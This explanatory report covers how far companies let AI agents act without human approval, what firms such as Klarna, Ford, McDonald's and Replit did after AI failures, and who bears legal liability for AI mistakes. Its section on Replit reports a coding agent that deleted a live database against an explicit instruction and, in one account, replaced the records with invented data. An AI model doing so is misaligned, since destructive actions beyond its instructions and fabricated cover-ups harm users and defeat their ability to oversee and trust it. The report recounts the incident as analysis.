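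Survey results agree more on full autonomy. The share of companies that would hand over consequential work with no person involved was 6% in the Harvard Business Review Analytic Services survey, 8% in G2's interviews, 8.5% in Caylent's and 13% in Dynatrace's. Gartner (2025), a business research company, found that 15% of 360 IT application leaders were considering, piloting or deploying fully autonomous agents. Tata Consultancy Services, an IT services company, surveyed more than 1,300 executives in 25 countries and found that 10% let agents make decisions across several business functions without a person's agreement, according to Sostav's *Только 10% компаний разрешают ИИ-агентам принимать решения без участия человека*. The questions differ, so the figures are close partly by luck, but no survey found a majority.

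*Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026), from the accountancy and consulting firm EY, reports the most delegation of important decisions. In EY's survey with Oxford Economics of 1,754 business and government leaders, 41% let agents make or approve material business decisions. Fewer let agents initiate financial transactions (21%) or sign and carry out contracts (19%). EY doesn't give the size limits on those transactions or contracts, and an agent that signs standard orders of up to £500 would presumably count.

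### What buyers demand and what they cancel

Tenders and contracts are better evidence than surveys because a supplier that cannot meet a clause loses the sale. For instance, a shop could require its supplier to keep every refund log for six years and block any payment above £500 until an employee approves it.

The interviews by Pan and colleagues include a few demands of this kind. One healthcare team's contracts forbid the model's developer to train on patient data. Security policies at some companies ban certain outside code libraries, so suppliers had to write their own. Agents serving outside customers had especially narrow workflows, including compulsory human approval at critical steps. The teams attributed this to trust and the money at stake. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams served business customers outside their own organisation, so these limits presumably reflect what buyers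 would accept as well as what engineers preferred. However, the contract terms concerned data privacy, which a fully autonomous agent could also respect.

Executives surveyed by Tata Consultancy Services ranked security, risk management and corporate governance above cost and speed of deployment when choosing AI products. That favours suppliers who can show their controls, but a buyer may want security without wanting a person in the process. G2 advises software vendors to build approval gates and audit trails, and to charge extra for governance features in their more expensive packages. This is G2's opinion of what customers would pay for, and comparing sales of packages with and without those features would show whether they do.

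Cancelled projects are another test, because they show what buyers would not keep paying for. In June 2025 Gartner (2025) predicted that companies would cancel more than 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. A Gartner analyst was still using the forecast in August 2026, according to DIGITAL X's *エージェント型AIプロジェクトは2027年末までに4割が中止、ガートナーが説く回避策* (2026). Its deadline is still a year away, and the available surveys measure different things. SnapLogic found that 54% of enterprises had abandoned agent projects, but that figure counts a company that dropped one project out of twenty the same as one that dropped them all. The IT services firm Cognizant surveyed 1,100 leaders of large companies and 100 start-ups, and ChannelNews' *Etude Cognizant : 25% des projets de déploiement d'IA annulés en 2026* reports that a quarter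 had suspended or abandoned an AI deployment, not necessarily an agent, in 2026.

Cancellations are also weak evidence for bounded AI, because the reported reasons do not show a preference for control. SnapLogic's respondents blamed unclear business value. Cognizant blamed poor data, underestimated computing needs and vague measures of success. A company that abandons an agent because it saves no money might have been equally disappointed by a system with an approval gate.

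A demotion, in which a company keeps an AI but narrows its powers, would be much stronger evidence than a shutdown that companies favour bounded AI. Gartner (2026) predicts that 40% of enterprises will demote or decommission autonomous agents by 2027, after incidents expose gaps in how they govern them, but it does not separate demotions from shutdowns. The nearest sign of demotion so far comes from VentureBeat's monthly polls. Plumb (2026) reports in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* that the share of companies that allow or plan software changes without human review fell from 75% in July to 56% in August 2026.

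### A lasting preference or a stopgap?

Many executives regard their caution about AI agents as temporary. Deloitte, which advises companies on adopting AI, surveyed 501 American business leaders between April and June 2026. News Anyway's *Most Businesses Struggle with Agentic AI Adoption, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026) reports that 70% named an inability to trust and govern agents as a barrier to wider use. Yet 61% expected agents to run most of their processes with little or no human involvement by 2030, though only 16% thought their processes were ready for that now. Help Net Security's *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone* (2026) reports on another survey, in which 90% of companies wanted to move towards autonomous IT operations within two years but 77% hesitated to let AI make an operational decision without human approval.

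Companies would remain more cautious than the word "autonomous" suggests. Most companies in the IT operations survey wanted AI to propose the work and people to oversee the key decisions. The specialists who run the systems favoured supervision more than their managers did. Dynatrace's respondents also expected people to stay involved in the long run, with a 60/40 balance in favour of human involvement for business applications and an even split for IT and customer support. That would be a fairly small change from the 69% of decisions that people verify now, although Dynatrace may not have measured the two in the same way.

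Pan and colleagues argue that human involvement could last as a deliberate design choice. They found that prototypes and research systems run for more steps without user input than deployed ones, and they read this as evidence that teams tighten the limits as an agent moves into real use. But they compared different systems at one point in time, so ambitious agents may instead rarely reach deployment, and the deployed ones may have been modest from the start. Either explanation fits a market that rejects unreliable autonomy, but the comparison doesn't show what the same teams would do with an agent that rarely failed.

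In EY's survey, only 6% of organisations said they could monitor most or all of their agents, detect errors and recover from them. In this group, 54% trusted agents to carry out financial transactions without prior approval, compared with 33% of the others. For regulatory filings, the shares were 46% and 24%. EY warns that this is a correlation, and companies that are comfortable with AI might be more inclined both to develop these controls and to trust agents. The break-even formula also predicts this pattern, since a company that can undo a mistake quickly loses less from each one.

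If EY's pattern holds, buyers will still want control over agents after they stop wanting approval gates. They would keep paying for spending caps, logs and the ability to halt an agent, and would use these controls to remove people from routine decisions and later from some consequential ones. An agent that files regulatory returns under strict permissions, with nobody approving them, is still partly bounded, but a person no longer makes the consequential decision.

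Companies may also keep or remove gates without knowing whether they are right to. Only 12 of 31 respondents in the survey by Pan and colleagues had compared their agent with the people or software it replaced, and 15 of the 20 interviewed teams had no set of test cases with known answers. Deloitte adds that many companies with agents in wide use had put them on low-risk work that earns little, where a high error rate does little damage and few people have reason to measure it. A company that uses an agent this way without measuring its errors cannot tell when the agent has passed the break-even error rate, and it learns little about whether it could safely remove the gate on work where mistakes do more damage.

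## What did companies do after chatbots and agents failed?

A company whose AI fails has to make a choice that in surveys is mostly hypothetical. It can shut the system down, add people, narrow what the system may do, or fix the fault and carry on. Adding people is the hardest of these to interpret, because it doesn't always restrict the AI. An employee who must approve each refund does restrict it, but one who only answers the calls it handles badly does not.

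### Klarna kept its chatbot

Journalists often cite Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, as the firm that tried AI and went back to people. Klarna stopped hiring for over a year, and in 2024 it said its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that Klarna had given too much weight to cost and ended up with "lower quality". He also said that customers should always be able to reach a person. Fortune (2025) reported that he had changed his position.

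The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025), which carries the Bloomberg interview, describes a much smaller change. The pilot began with two people working remotely, an arrangement Siemiatkowski compared to Uber. He hoped the scheme would eventually replace the few thousand agents Klarna used through outside contractors, so most of the new staff would replace other people rather than the chatbot. He also expected Klarna's own workforce to shrink from 3,000 to about 2,500 within a year as people left.

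Meanwhile the chatbot took on more work. Later that month, *Klarna Isn't Backing Down from AI in Customer Service* (March, 2025) reported that it was doing the work of 800 agents. By the third quarter of 2025 the figure was 853, according to CX Dive, a trade publication, and Klarna claimed savings of $60 million. Its quarterly spending on customer service and operations still rose from $42 million to $50 million over the year, but active users grew by 32%, so the cost per user fell by about a tenth.

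It is harder to tell whether quality suffered. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told CX Dive that customers complained of generic answers and of a chatbot that could not handle complicated questions. Klarna claimed that customers were as satisfied with the chatbot as with human agents. These accounts could both be true, because the chatbot gets the easy questions. A customer asking when the next payment is due is easier to please than one disputing a purchase, so equal satisfaction scores don't show that the chatbot and the human agents do equally good work. To compare them, Klarna would have to send both the same mix of questions.

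Siemiatkowski divides work between the chatbot and people by difficulty and by what the customer wants. He did not say that decisions involving more money should go to a person, which is what a bounded system would require. ITPro reported that he later described human customer service as "a VIP thing", which suggests that Klarna sees it as a premium feature. This does not mean that Klarna thinks its chatbot has too much power.

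### Ford added engineers and kept its AI

Accounts of Ford's case have been more distorted. OECD's *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers After AI Quality Control Failures Lead to Recalls* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, states that the carmaker replaced experienced engineers with AI and then rehired 350 of them. IBTimes UK's *AI Backfires at Ford* describes "Hundreds of Sacked Experts" returning to repair the damage. But IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* points out that Ford never said all 350 had lost their jobs to AI.

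In Transport Topics' *Ford Has Been Rehiring Quality Inspectors as AI Falls Short*, chief operating officer Kumar Galhotra said the company had relied more and more on automated quality systems without getting the results it wanted. Charles Poon, who runs hardware engineering, said Ford had mistakenly thought that giving AI its design requirements would be enough to produce a high-quality product. Over three years Ford added more than 350 experienced specialists. Many were former employees and others came from suppliers, but the total includes existing staff, since Ford's statement, reproduced in Rosenholtz's *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short*, says they came "through internal promotions or new talent". In its own announcement, Ford (2026) says it hired roughly 300.

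According to IBTimes UK's *Ford Says 350 Veterans Helped Reduce New-Car Problems by 21%*, Ford has shed about 5,300 salaried jobs since 2020, and many experienced engineers left before anyone had captured their knowledge in the data for its AI tools. These facts give the mistaken version of the story some basis, but neither shows that Ford dismissed the engineers because it had AI to do their work.

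The veterans train younger engineers, improve the AI tools and run compulsory weekly reviews of new designs. These reviews resemble an approval gate because they come before a design reaches the factory, but they cover the engineers' work as well as the AI's. Ford did not cut back on AI elsewhere. *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that one vision system uses more than 1,000 cameras in 33 plants to check hoses and electrical connections. When it finds a fault, it alerts a worker, who corrects it. *Ford learned the hard way that AI can't replace experienced engineers* (Jacobs) adds that Ford now runs more than 100,000 AI-driven software tests and uses AI within clearer limits than before.

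In the 2026 J.D. Power survey of new-car buyers, owners reported 152 problems per 100 Fords, down from 193 a year earlier. The industry average fell from 192 to 175, so Ford improved more than twice as much. The engineers can't take all the credit, because over the same few years Ford also merged its engineering, manufacturing and supply teams under one manager, replaced about two-thirds of the senior leaders in those areas and brought suppliers into the design process earlier. The largest gain was in infotainment, which Ford credits to better software.

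Of these cases, Ford's most closely fits the argument that costly errors favour control, because Ford paid for the defects. Rogelberg puts its recall costs at $4.8 billion a year by mid-2024. Nobody has published an estimate of how much of that came from faults the AI missed, so it isn't possible to tell whether the engineers were worth their cost. It is also unclear how long Ford will need them. Rosenholtz concludes that they are training their own replacements. Ford has not said so, but better tools would lower the error rate and so reduce the value of each review.

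### A bank, a drive-through and a deleted database

Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing a voice bot to answer calls. The bank said the bot had reduced the number of calls reaching staff, but the employees' union said calls were rising and managers were offering overtime to cope. In August the bank apologised for the cuts and reversed them, admitting that it had not properly considered everything relevant when it decided the jobs were unnecessary. It did not announce any new limits on the bot.

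McDonald's went further. It had tested automated order-taking, developed with IBM, at more than 100 American drive-throughs, and customers had posted videos of absurd mistakes. In June 2024 it told its franchisees that it would switch the system off by late July. It published no error rates and said it still expected voice ordering to have a place in its restaurants. McDonald's made the most complete withdrawal even though its mistakes were the cheapest, since a wrong order costs a few dollars and a worker can fix it at the window. But drive-through mistakes happen in front of the customer and slow the queue, and customers notice nearly all of them, while a chatbot's poor answer might go unnoticed.

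The third case involved a coding agent made by Replit, which sells software for building applications. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with the agent when it deleted the live database, although he had told it to make no further changes. Inc. Russia, without naming Replit, relays an account by Cisco's president, Jeetu Patel, that seems to describe the same incident. In Patel's version, the agent replaced the deleted data with invented data and then apologised. Lemkin eventually recovered his records.

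Replit's response is the clearest example of a company making its AI more bounded. Lemkin's order to stop was only text, which the model could fail to follow. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones, so that an agent working on a test database could not damage a live one, and would add a mode in which the agent could plan but not change code. These changes reduced the loss from an error without putting a person in charge of each step. The agent could still make as many errors as before, but in a test database they would do little harm. In the break-even formula, Replit lowered *L* instead of incurring *c*.

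| Company | What it did with the AI | What it did with people | Narrower limits on the AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klarna | Kept it and gave it more work | Recruited some, so that customers can reach a person | None announced |
| Ford | Kept it and improved its data | Added more than 350 specialists | Some, including weekly design reviews |
| Commonwealth Bank | Announced no withdrawal | Kept 45 jobs it had planned to cut | None announced |
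| McDonald's | Ended the test | Staff took the orders again | Switched it off |
| Replit | Repaired it and carried on | No new reviewers announced | Yes, by keeping it away from live data |

Customer complaints only partly explain how companies responded. Companies also seem to add staff when the AI answers badly and restrict it when it does something harmful, though five cases are too few to establish this. Klarna and Commonwealth Bank had poor service or overworked staff, and more staff was an obvious remedy for both. Replit's agent took an action that should never have been possible, and extra support staff would not have prevented it. If the pattern holds, chatbot failures will be weak evidence of demand for bounded AI, and failures of agents that can move money or alter records will be much stronger evidence. A bad answer can also cost a company money directly, as when a tribunal ordered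 Air Canada in 2024 to compensate a passenger its chatbot had misinformed.

The cases are also a skewed sample because all of them became public, through a chief executive's interview, a union complaint or evidence posted by a customer. Companies that quietly narrowed an agent's access after a near miss had no reason to announce it, and some failures go unnoticed even within the company. Inc. Russia reports that George Kurtz, chief executive of the security firm CrowdStrike, disclosed two agent incidents at very large American companies, both discovered by accident. CrowdStrike's technology chief added that most corporate logs do not distinguish an agent's actions from those of the person operating it. Such logs make it harder for a company to learn from its mistakes, though CrowdStrike has a commercial interest in pointing out the problem because it sells products to address it.

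### Surveys of rehiring and rollback

Surveys suggest that reversals like these are common, but they measure different things. The staffing firm Robert Half surveyed 2,000 American hiring managers. IBTimes UK reports that 32% said their organisation had cut a role or let someone go mainly because of productivity gains from AI or automation, and had later rehired for exactly that role. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026) gives the figure as about 29%, so three in ten is the safest estimate. A large company would count even if it had done this only once.

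Among managers who reported rehiring, 40% said AI could not replace people's knowledge of the organisation, 38% said the work needed more human oversight or quality control than they had expected, and 35% were disappointed by the productivity gains. Only the second reason directly concerns control, and about 12% of all the managers surveyed gave it. Even their companies may have wanted somebody to correct the AI's work afterwards, without wanting to restrict what it did.

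TechSpot also describes an October 2025 Gartner survey of 321 customer-service leaders, in which only 20% had reduced headcount while adopting AI. This is hard to reconcile with Robert Half's result, since a company must cut a job before it can refill it. Robert Half's survey covered every department, including finance, where 44% reported a reversal, and its respondents may have blamed AI for cuts that had several causes. Robert Half also makes money by filling vacancies, so it has a commercial interest in reports of rehiring.

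Sinch, which sells communications software to businesses, surveyed 2,527 senior decision-makers in ten countries. *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* reports that 74% said their company had rolled back or shut down an AI agent that dealt with customers. Yet 98% were increasing their spending on AI in 2026, and 62% had agents in use. If the percentages refer to the same companies, at least 36% had withdrawn one agent while still running another.

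A company that restored last week's version for an afternoon and one that closed its chatbot for good would both answer "rolled back or shut down", and neither has necessarily narrowed the agent's powers. ITPro's *The AI rollback nobody wants to talk about* offers a plausible explanation for such numbers. Anushree Verma, an analyst at Gartner, told ITPro that companies were keen to move more agents into use in 2026 but would struggle to keep those without tangible value. Dropping an agent for that reason is ordinary budgeting rather than a demand for control.

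Exposure of customer data was the most common reason companies gave Sinch for withdrawing an agent, followed by invented answers or harm to the brand. In 16% of cases, the company could not work out what had gone wrong. These withdrawals result from poor auditability, because a company that can't diagnose a fault can't repair it and must either switch the agent off or run it knowing the fault could return.

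Companies with the most mature controls had withdrawn agents more often, at 81%. Sinch's product chief, Daniel Morris, says these companies see failures sooner, which fits what CrowdStrike says about logs. They may also have more agents to withdraw, or may have developed their controls only after a failure. Sinch found that satisfaction with communications infrastructure predicted success better than spending or governance did, but it sells that infrastructure, so the finding needs independent confirmation.

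### Do companies that suffer failures remove people faster?

In June 2026, VentureBeat, a technology publication that polls companies monthly about their agents, surveyed 157 companies with at least 100 employees. In the past year, half had released an agent or other language-model feature that passed the company's own tests and then failed in front of customers, and a quarter had done so more than once. Only 5% fully trusted automated tests, yet 66% allowed new releases based on automated tests alone or were preparing to.

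VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) divides that 66% into 34% who already allowed such releases, for low-risk agents only, and 33% who were adapting their systems to allow them within a year (the parts exceed the total because of rounding). The question also concerned the release of new versions of an agent, not the actions the agent takes once it is running. A company could let software approve every update to its refund agent and still require an employee to approve each refund above £500. The result therefore shows companies removing human approval of releases, but not what they do with their other checks.

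Removing that gate is still risky if nothing replaces it. Only about a quarter of the companies checked the quality of live output as it was produced. The rest would depend on customers or later inspections to find faults the tests missed.

In July, among 108 companies, the failure rate was almost unchanged at 49%, but the share who fully trusted automated tests had nearly tripled. Most of the increase came from companies that had not had a failure, according to a summary of VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations*. Companies that had had a failure trusted the tests much less, but they were more likely to be taking people out of the release process. Renascence, a consultancy that wrote up the results, puts the share doing so at 85%.

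The summary says that failure accelerates the move to autonomy, which would contradict the expectation that expensive mistakes make companies more cautious. The data are too weak to support this claim. The 85% figure describes about 53 companies, and VentureBeat's respondents choose to take part, so *Enterprise AI is entering an evaluation gap* warns that the June results are directional, not precise. VentureBeat also surveyed each company only once, so its data can show that failure and automation occur together, but not which came first.

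Two other explanations would produce the same pattern. First, a company that releases many agents has more chances to fail and more reason to automate its releases. If each agent has a 5% chance of a customer-facing failure in a year, a company with twenty agents has a 64% chance of at least one, even if it is as careful as a company with one agent. Second, companies that had already dropped human review may have failed more often as a result, in which case the failures would be evidence for keeping human review.

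It could also be a sensible lesson from failure. If people reviewed and approved the failed release, the company has reason to think that its reviewers catch fewer errors than it assumed. In the formula, the error rate *p* has gone up, which favours a gate, but the share of errors caught, *d*, has gone down, which counts against one. If reviewers miss most of what matters, it makes sense to spend the money on something else. Nidhi Aggarwal, the product chief at the security company HackerOne, takes this view in IT Brew's *AI agents learned to talk big in 2026*. She says agents work too quickly for a person in the loop to govern them, so companies should limit the damage an action can do and keep a record of it. Other companies wait. Tim Chang of Thales, which also sells security products, told IT Brew that some customers do not deploy agents where no accepted standard exists.

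A company following Aggarwal's approach would respond to the same failure by giving up reviewers and adding limits, much as Replit did with its databases. Under VentureBeat's question, that company would count as moving towards autonomy, even though its agent might have become more bounded. To detect this, VentureBeat would have to ask the same companies, before and after a failure, both who approves an agent's release and what agents may do without approval.

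## Who pays when an AI system makes a mistake?

The break-even formula treats *L* as the deployer's loss, but the law and the deployer's contracts determine who bears it. If someone else bears it, the deployer has less reason to pay for an approval gate.

Suppose the kettle shop's agent promises a customer a refund that the shop's policy does not allow. The customer loses money unless the shop honours the promise. If the agent instead pays a customer £4,000 when it should have paid £40, the shop loses the difference unless the customer sends it back. A customer who loses money can sue the shop for misleading them or for carelessness, or sue the developer over a defective product. The shop can try to recover its own loss from the developer under their contract.

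### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and the same day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline offered reduced bereavement fares, and according to its chatbot, passengers who had already travelled could claim one within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the chatbot's answer linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline would not consider requests after the trip.

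Moffatt bought flights both ways and applied for the refund on 17 November, well within the 90 days. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The airline offered a $200 coupon, and Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decided it in 2024 (*Moffatt v. Air Canada*).

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He wrote that a chatbot is just part of the airline's website, and that the airline is responsible for everything on it.

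Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement that causes a loss to someone who reasonably relies on it. Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care, the answer was wrong, and the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute without the promise of a refund, and Rivers found this reliance reasonable because customers should not have to check one part of a website against another.

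The tribunal awarded the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what the bereavement fares would have cost, which it put at 650.88 Canadian dollars. With interest and the tribunal's fee, Air Canada owed $812.02. (The two fares listed in the decision add up to $10 more than the total Rivers used, so the award seems to be $10 too low.)

This was a small claim in which Moffatt had no lawyer and an employee represented Air Canada. The airline did not supply the contract terms it relied on or explain how its chatbot worked. The decision therefore leaves open whether a company could defend itself with a clear contract term, or with records showing that it had tested the chatbot properly.

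### Rulings since 2025

In May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, ruled against Aesthetify, a cosmetic medicine company whose chatbot had described its two managing directors, both doctors, as specialists in fields such as plastic and aesthetic surgery. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW brought the case and makes the judgment available. According to the judgment, the company's website had advertised the specialist titles of other doctors on its staff but had never claimed that the two directors were specialists.

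The court banned the claims and rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) lists the ruling as not final and open to appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. The law firm DLA Piper, in *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), says the Canadian and German decisions may be a sign that courts are in effect holding companies strictly liable (without proof of fault) for their chatbots' statements. That slightly overstates the Canadian case, because Rivers did find a lack of care, though on very little evidence.

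Two weeks later, the Munich regional court granted publishers an injunction against Google over its AI Overviews, search summaries that had wrongly linked two publishing companies to fraud and subscription traps. Google argued that it only displayed other people's information and was liable only after somebody had told it of an obvious violation (LG München I, 2026). The court treated the summaries as Google's own content and set fines of up to €250,000 for each breach. PPC Land (2026) describes three grounds: the summaries use their own words, they contain claims found in no source, and victims would otherwise have no remedy. The court also rejected the defence that users can check for themselves, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026).

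A Chinese court, by contrast, did not make the provider pay. In June 2025 a user asked a chatbot about a university and got a description of a campus that did not exist. When the user objected, the chatbot promised 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if it was wrong and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user sued for nearly 10,000 yuan, Sixth Tone reported, and the court dismissed the claim. According to Ivy Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, the court held that the promise did not bind the provider because it did not express the provider's intent. The court also classed generative AI as a service, to which China's strict product liability does not apply, so the user had to show fault. Song and Wang report that the provider met its duty of care by using the industry's common techniques for improving accuracy and warning users about errors.

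The facts explain much of the difference. Air Canada's chatbot answered a buyer's question about the airline's own prices, while the Chinese chatbot, a general assistant, answered a question about somebody else's campus. The kettle shop's case is much closer to Air Canada's. Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* explains that even if a court held that the shop's agent had no power to bind it, the customer might still have a claim for misrepresentation or for having relied on the answer.

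All these rulings concern what an AI system stated. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (June 2026) called responsibility for agents that buy, pay or delete things "wide open". As of that month, DLA Piper had found no decided American case like the German one.

The shop would therefore have to rely on older law to recover its £4,000. A payer can usually reclaim money sent by mistake, although in England a recipient who has already spent it in good faith may have a defence. Recovering the money can take years. In 2020 Citibank meant to pay interest to lenders to the cosmetics company Revlon, but sent them almost $900 million. Three people had approved the transfer, and no AI was involved. Some lenders refused to return about $500 million. A judge sided with them in 2021, and an appeal court reversed the decision in 2022.

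Air Canada would presumably have lost the same case if an employee had given Moffatt the same wrong answer. The law makes the deployer pay whether a person or an AI makes the mistake, so the break-even formula doesn't change. But in negligence law, the gate can also serve as evidence that the deployer took care.

### Reasonable care, and California's AB 316

English law has not settled how much supervision of a chatbot counts as reasonable. Legal 500's *Deploying Chatbots, Don't Overlook The Legal Risks* (2026) lists the open questions, including how often a company should test and audit the answers, which warnings work, and when a failure to supervise becomes negligent. While these questions remain open, a cautious deployer will want evidence of its supervision to show a court, which Air Canada did not have. Liang advises AI providers to keep incident logs and dated versions of their warnings,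 which would give them an audit trail to use in court.

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This is close to the argument that Rivers found in Air Canada's submission. A supporting letter from the University of San Diego (2025) describes the bill as clarifying what even its opponents agreed the law should be. The version that the Senate Judiciary Committee analysed that June, in *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), simply banned the defence.

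The final text, as given in GovBuddy's *AB 316*, keeps the defendant's other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". The shop could not argue that the agent acted alone, but it could still argue that nobody could have foreseen a payment of a hundred times the right amount, or that the developer was mostly to blame.

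The foreseeability defence may matter most. An agent that chooses its own steps is more likely to do something its owner never imagined, so the more autonomy a deployer grants, the easier it may be to call a particular mistake unforeseeable. The customer would answer that the shop only needed to foresee that an agent with access to its bank account might pay the wrong amount, not this exact payment. If courts accept that answer, AB 316 will give deployers a reason to limit what agents can do. If they don't, a company that understands its agent less well could gain a defence.

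### Product liability for the developer

A customer might prefer to sue the developer. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, the claimant must show that a product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but need not show that anyone was careless. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) and Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) describe the main changes for software.

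| | Directive of 1985 | Revised directive |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Written with physical goods in mind | Covered, including AI systems and cloud services |
| Faults that appear after sale | Usually a defence for the manufacturer | No defence if they come from updates, missing safety updates or learning under its control |
| Damage | Injury, and property damage above €500 | Adds medically recognised psychological harm and loss of non-professional data, and drops the €500 threshold |
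| Proof | The claimant proves defect and cause | Courts may presume either one where the technology makes proof excessively difficult |
| Evidence | Left to national procedure | Courts can order disclosure, and may presume a defect if the defendant refuses |

The last two rows show how poor auditability can increase a developer's liability. A developer that kept no usable records could find it hard to rebut a presumption that its product was defective.

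The directive would not help a customer who is £40 short on a refund, however, because it covers only injury, damaged property and lost data. Only natural persons can claim, so the shop cannot use it against the developer either. It would matter if the agent told a customer that the cracked kettle was safe and the customer was scalded. It could also matter to someone whose agent deleted their family photographs, although a business that lost its customer database would have no claim under it. *Directive 2024/2853* (EUR-Lex, 2024) leaves claims based on contract or fault to national law.

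Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), it covers products placed on the market after 8 December, corrected from 9 December in the original text. In about August, Reed Smith counted three states that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws and twelve that had not got as far as a draft. Eversheds Sutherland, in an article dated 3 November, counted only Hungary and Croatia. Lithuania's parliament passed its law in June, but it takes effect only in December, which may explain the difference.

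An EU directive has to be written into national law, so consumers in countries that do this late will probably have to rely on the old rules for some time. The new rules will also differ between countries. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the drafts keep the development risk defence, which protects a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time. Finland's does not. A developer whose model failed in a way that no known test would have revealed might escape liability in Germany but not in Finland. In Britain, the Law Commission proposed in October 2026 to treat software and AI as products, with a final report expected in late 2027.

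### How contracts move the loss to the deployer

The shop's best hope of recovering the refund is therefore its contract with the software supplier. Software suppliers usually protect themselves in three ways. A disclaimer denies any promise that the output is correct. A cap limits what the supplier will pay, often to the fees of the past twelve months. An indemnity is a promise by one side to cover claims that outsiders bring against the other, and either side can give one.

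In its 2024 terms of use for individuals, OpenAI told users to check output for accuracy, with human review where appropriate, and capped its own liability at $100 or twelve months' payments, whichever was greater. Indemnities that protect customers tend to be narrow. Since 2023 Microsoft has promised to defend business customers against copyright claims over the output of its Copilot assistants, provided that they use the built-in filters. That promise would not cover a wrong refund.

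Suppose the shop pays its developer £24,000 a year. After a faulty update, the agent pays 50 customers £4,000 each instead of £40 before anyone notices, and none of them returns the money. The shop has lost £198,000. With a liability cap of twelve months' fees, it could recover at most £24,000, so it would bear at least 88% of the loss even if the fault was entirely the developer's.

The shop may recover nothing if the contract required it to review payments and it had stopped doing so. Barnes Law's *AI Liability In Business Contracts* (2026) recommends allocating the risk of unreliable output through human-review requirements, limitation clauses and exclusion clauses. Under such a contract, ending the review lets more errors through and weakens the shop's claim for them.

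A large bank can negotiate better terms than a small shop, and a developer that trusts its agent could offer to bear more of the losses to win customers. If developers start to compete on liability caps, the risk of losses will become a weaker reason for customers to keep approval gates, especially where agents are already reliable.

### The human who signs off

A gate provides evidence of care even if the reviewer catches nothing, so the reviewer could become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish termed a "moral crumple zone", the person nearest to an automated system who takes the blame when it fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation by putting the blame on a person. Elish's examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of Air France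 flight 447.

In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. Prosecutors decided that there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but they charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Vasquez had been looking at a phone and so was not blameless. But people are bad at watching a machine that rarely needs help, and Uber had designed the job that way.

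A shop employee who accepts 300 prepared refunds an hour catches almost no errors. Whether this review is worth its cost depends on the kind of liability. If the shop is strictly liable, a reviewer who catches nothing is a waste of money. If the shop is liable only for carelessness, the same reviewer might be worth the wages, because having one might persuade a court that the shop took care. Fault-based liability can therefore lead businesses to pay for human approval even if the reviewer exercises no real judgment.

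The customer should not lose out, because employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence. The employee may lose their job or, as happened in Arizona, end up with a criminal record. The developer may benefit, because the shop's approval of a payment is good evidence that the mistake was the shop's. The shop as a whole, not just the employee, then takes blame that might otherwise fall on the developer.

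Good records make it harder to pass off a sham review as a real one. A log with one approval every twelve seconds would be strong evidence that nobody was reviewing anything, and a customer's lawyer could ask for it. The shop then has to choose between a review that would survive inspection and a smaller audit trail, and the smaller trail is clearly cheaper unless a court or regulator demands the records. Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework* describes one such demand, a decree in force since 30 September 2026 that requires trained staff to check AI output, and document the check, before police act on it against individuals.

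### Where liability is weak

Moffatt spent about fifteen months pursuing $650, and most people wouldn't. Suppose an agent's mistake costs a customer $650, and one customer in twenty goes to a tribunal, where the company ends up paying $800. The company then loses an average of $40 per mistake. With the review cost ($1.50) and catch rate (four errors in five) used earlier, the gate pays for itself at error rates above 0.29% if the company bears the customers' whole loss, but only above 4.7% if it loses $40 per mistake. Between those two rates, the gate would save customers more than it costs, but the company would lose money by keeping it. Class actions and consumer associations can narrow that gap. It took an association to bring the Hamm case, in which each patient may have lost little.

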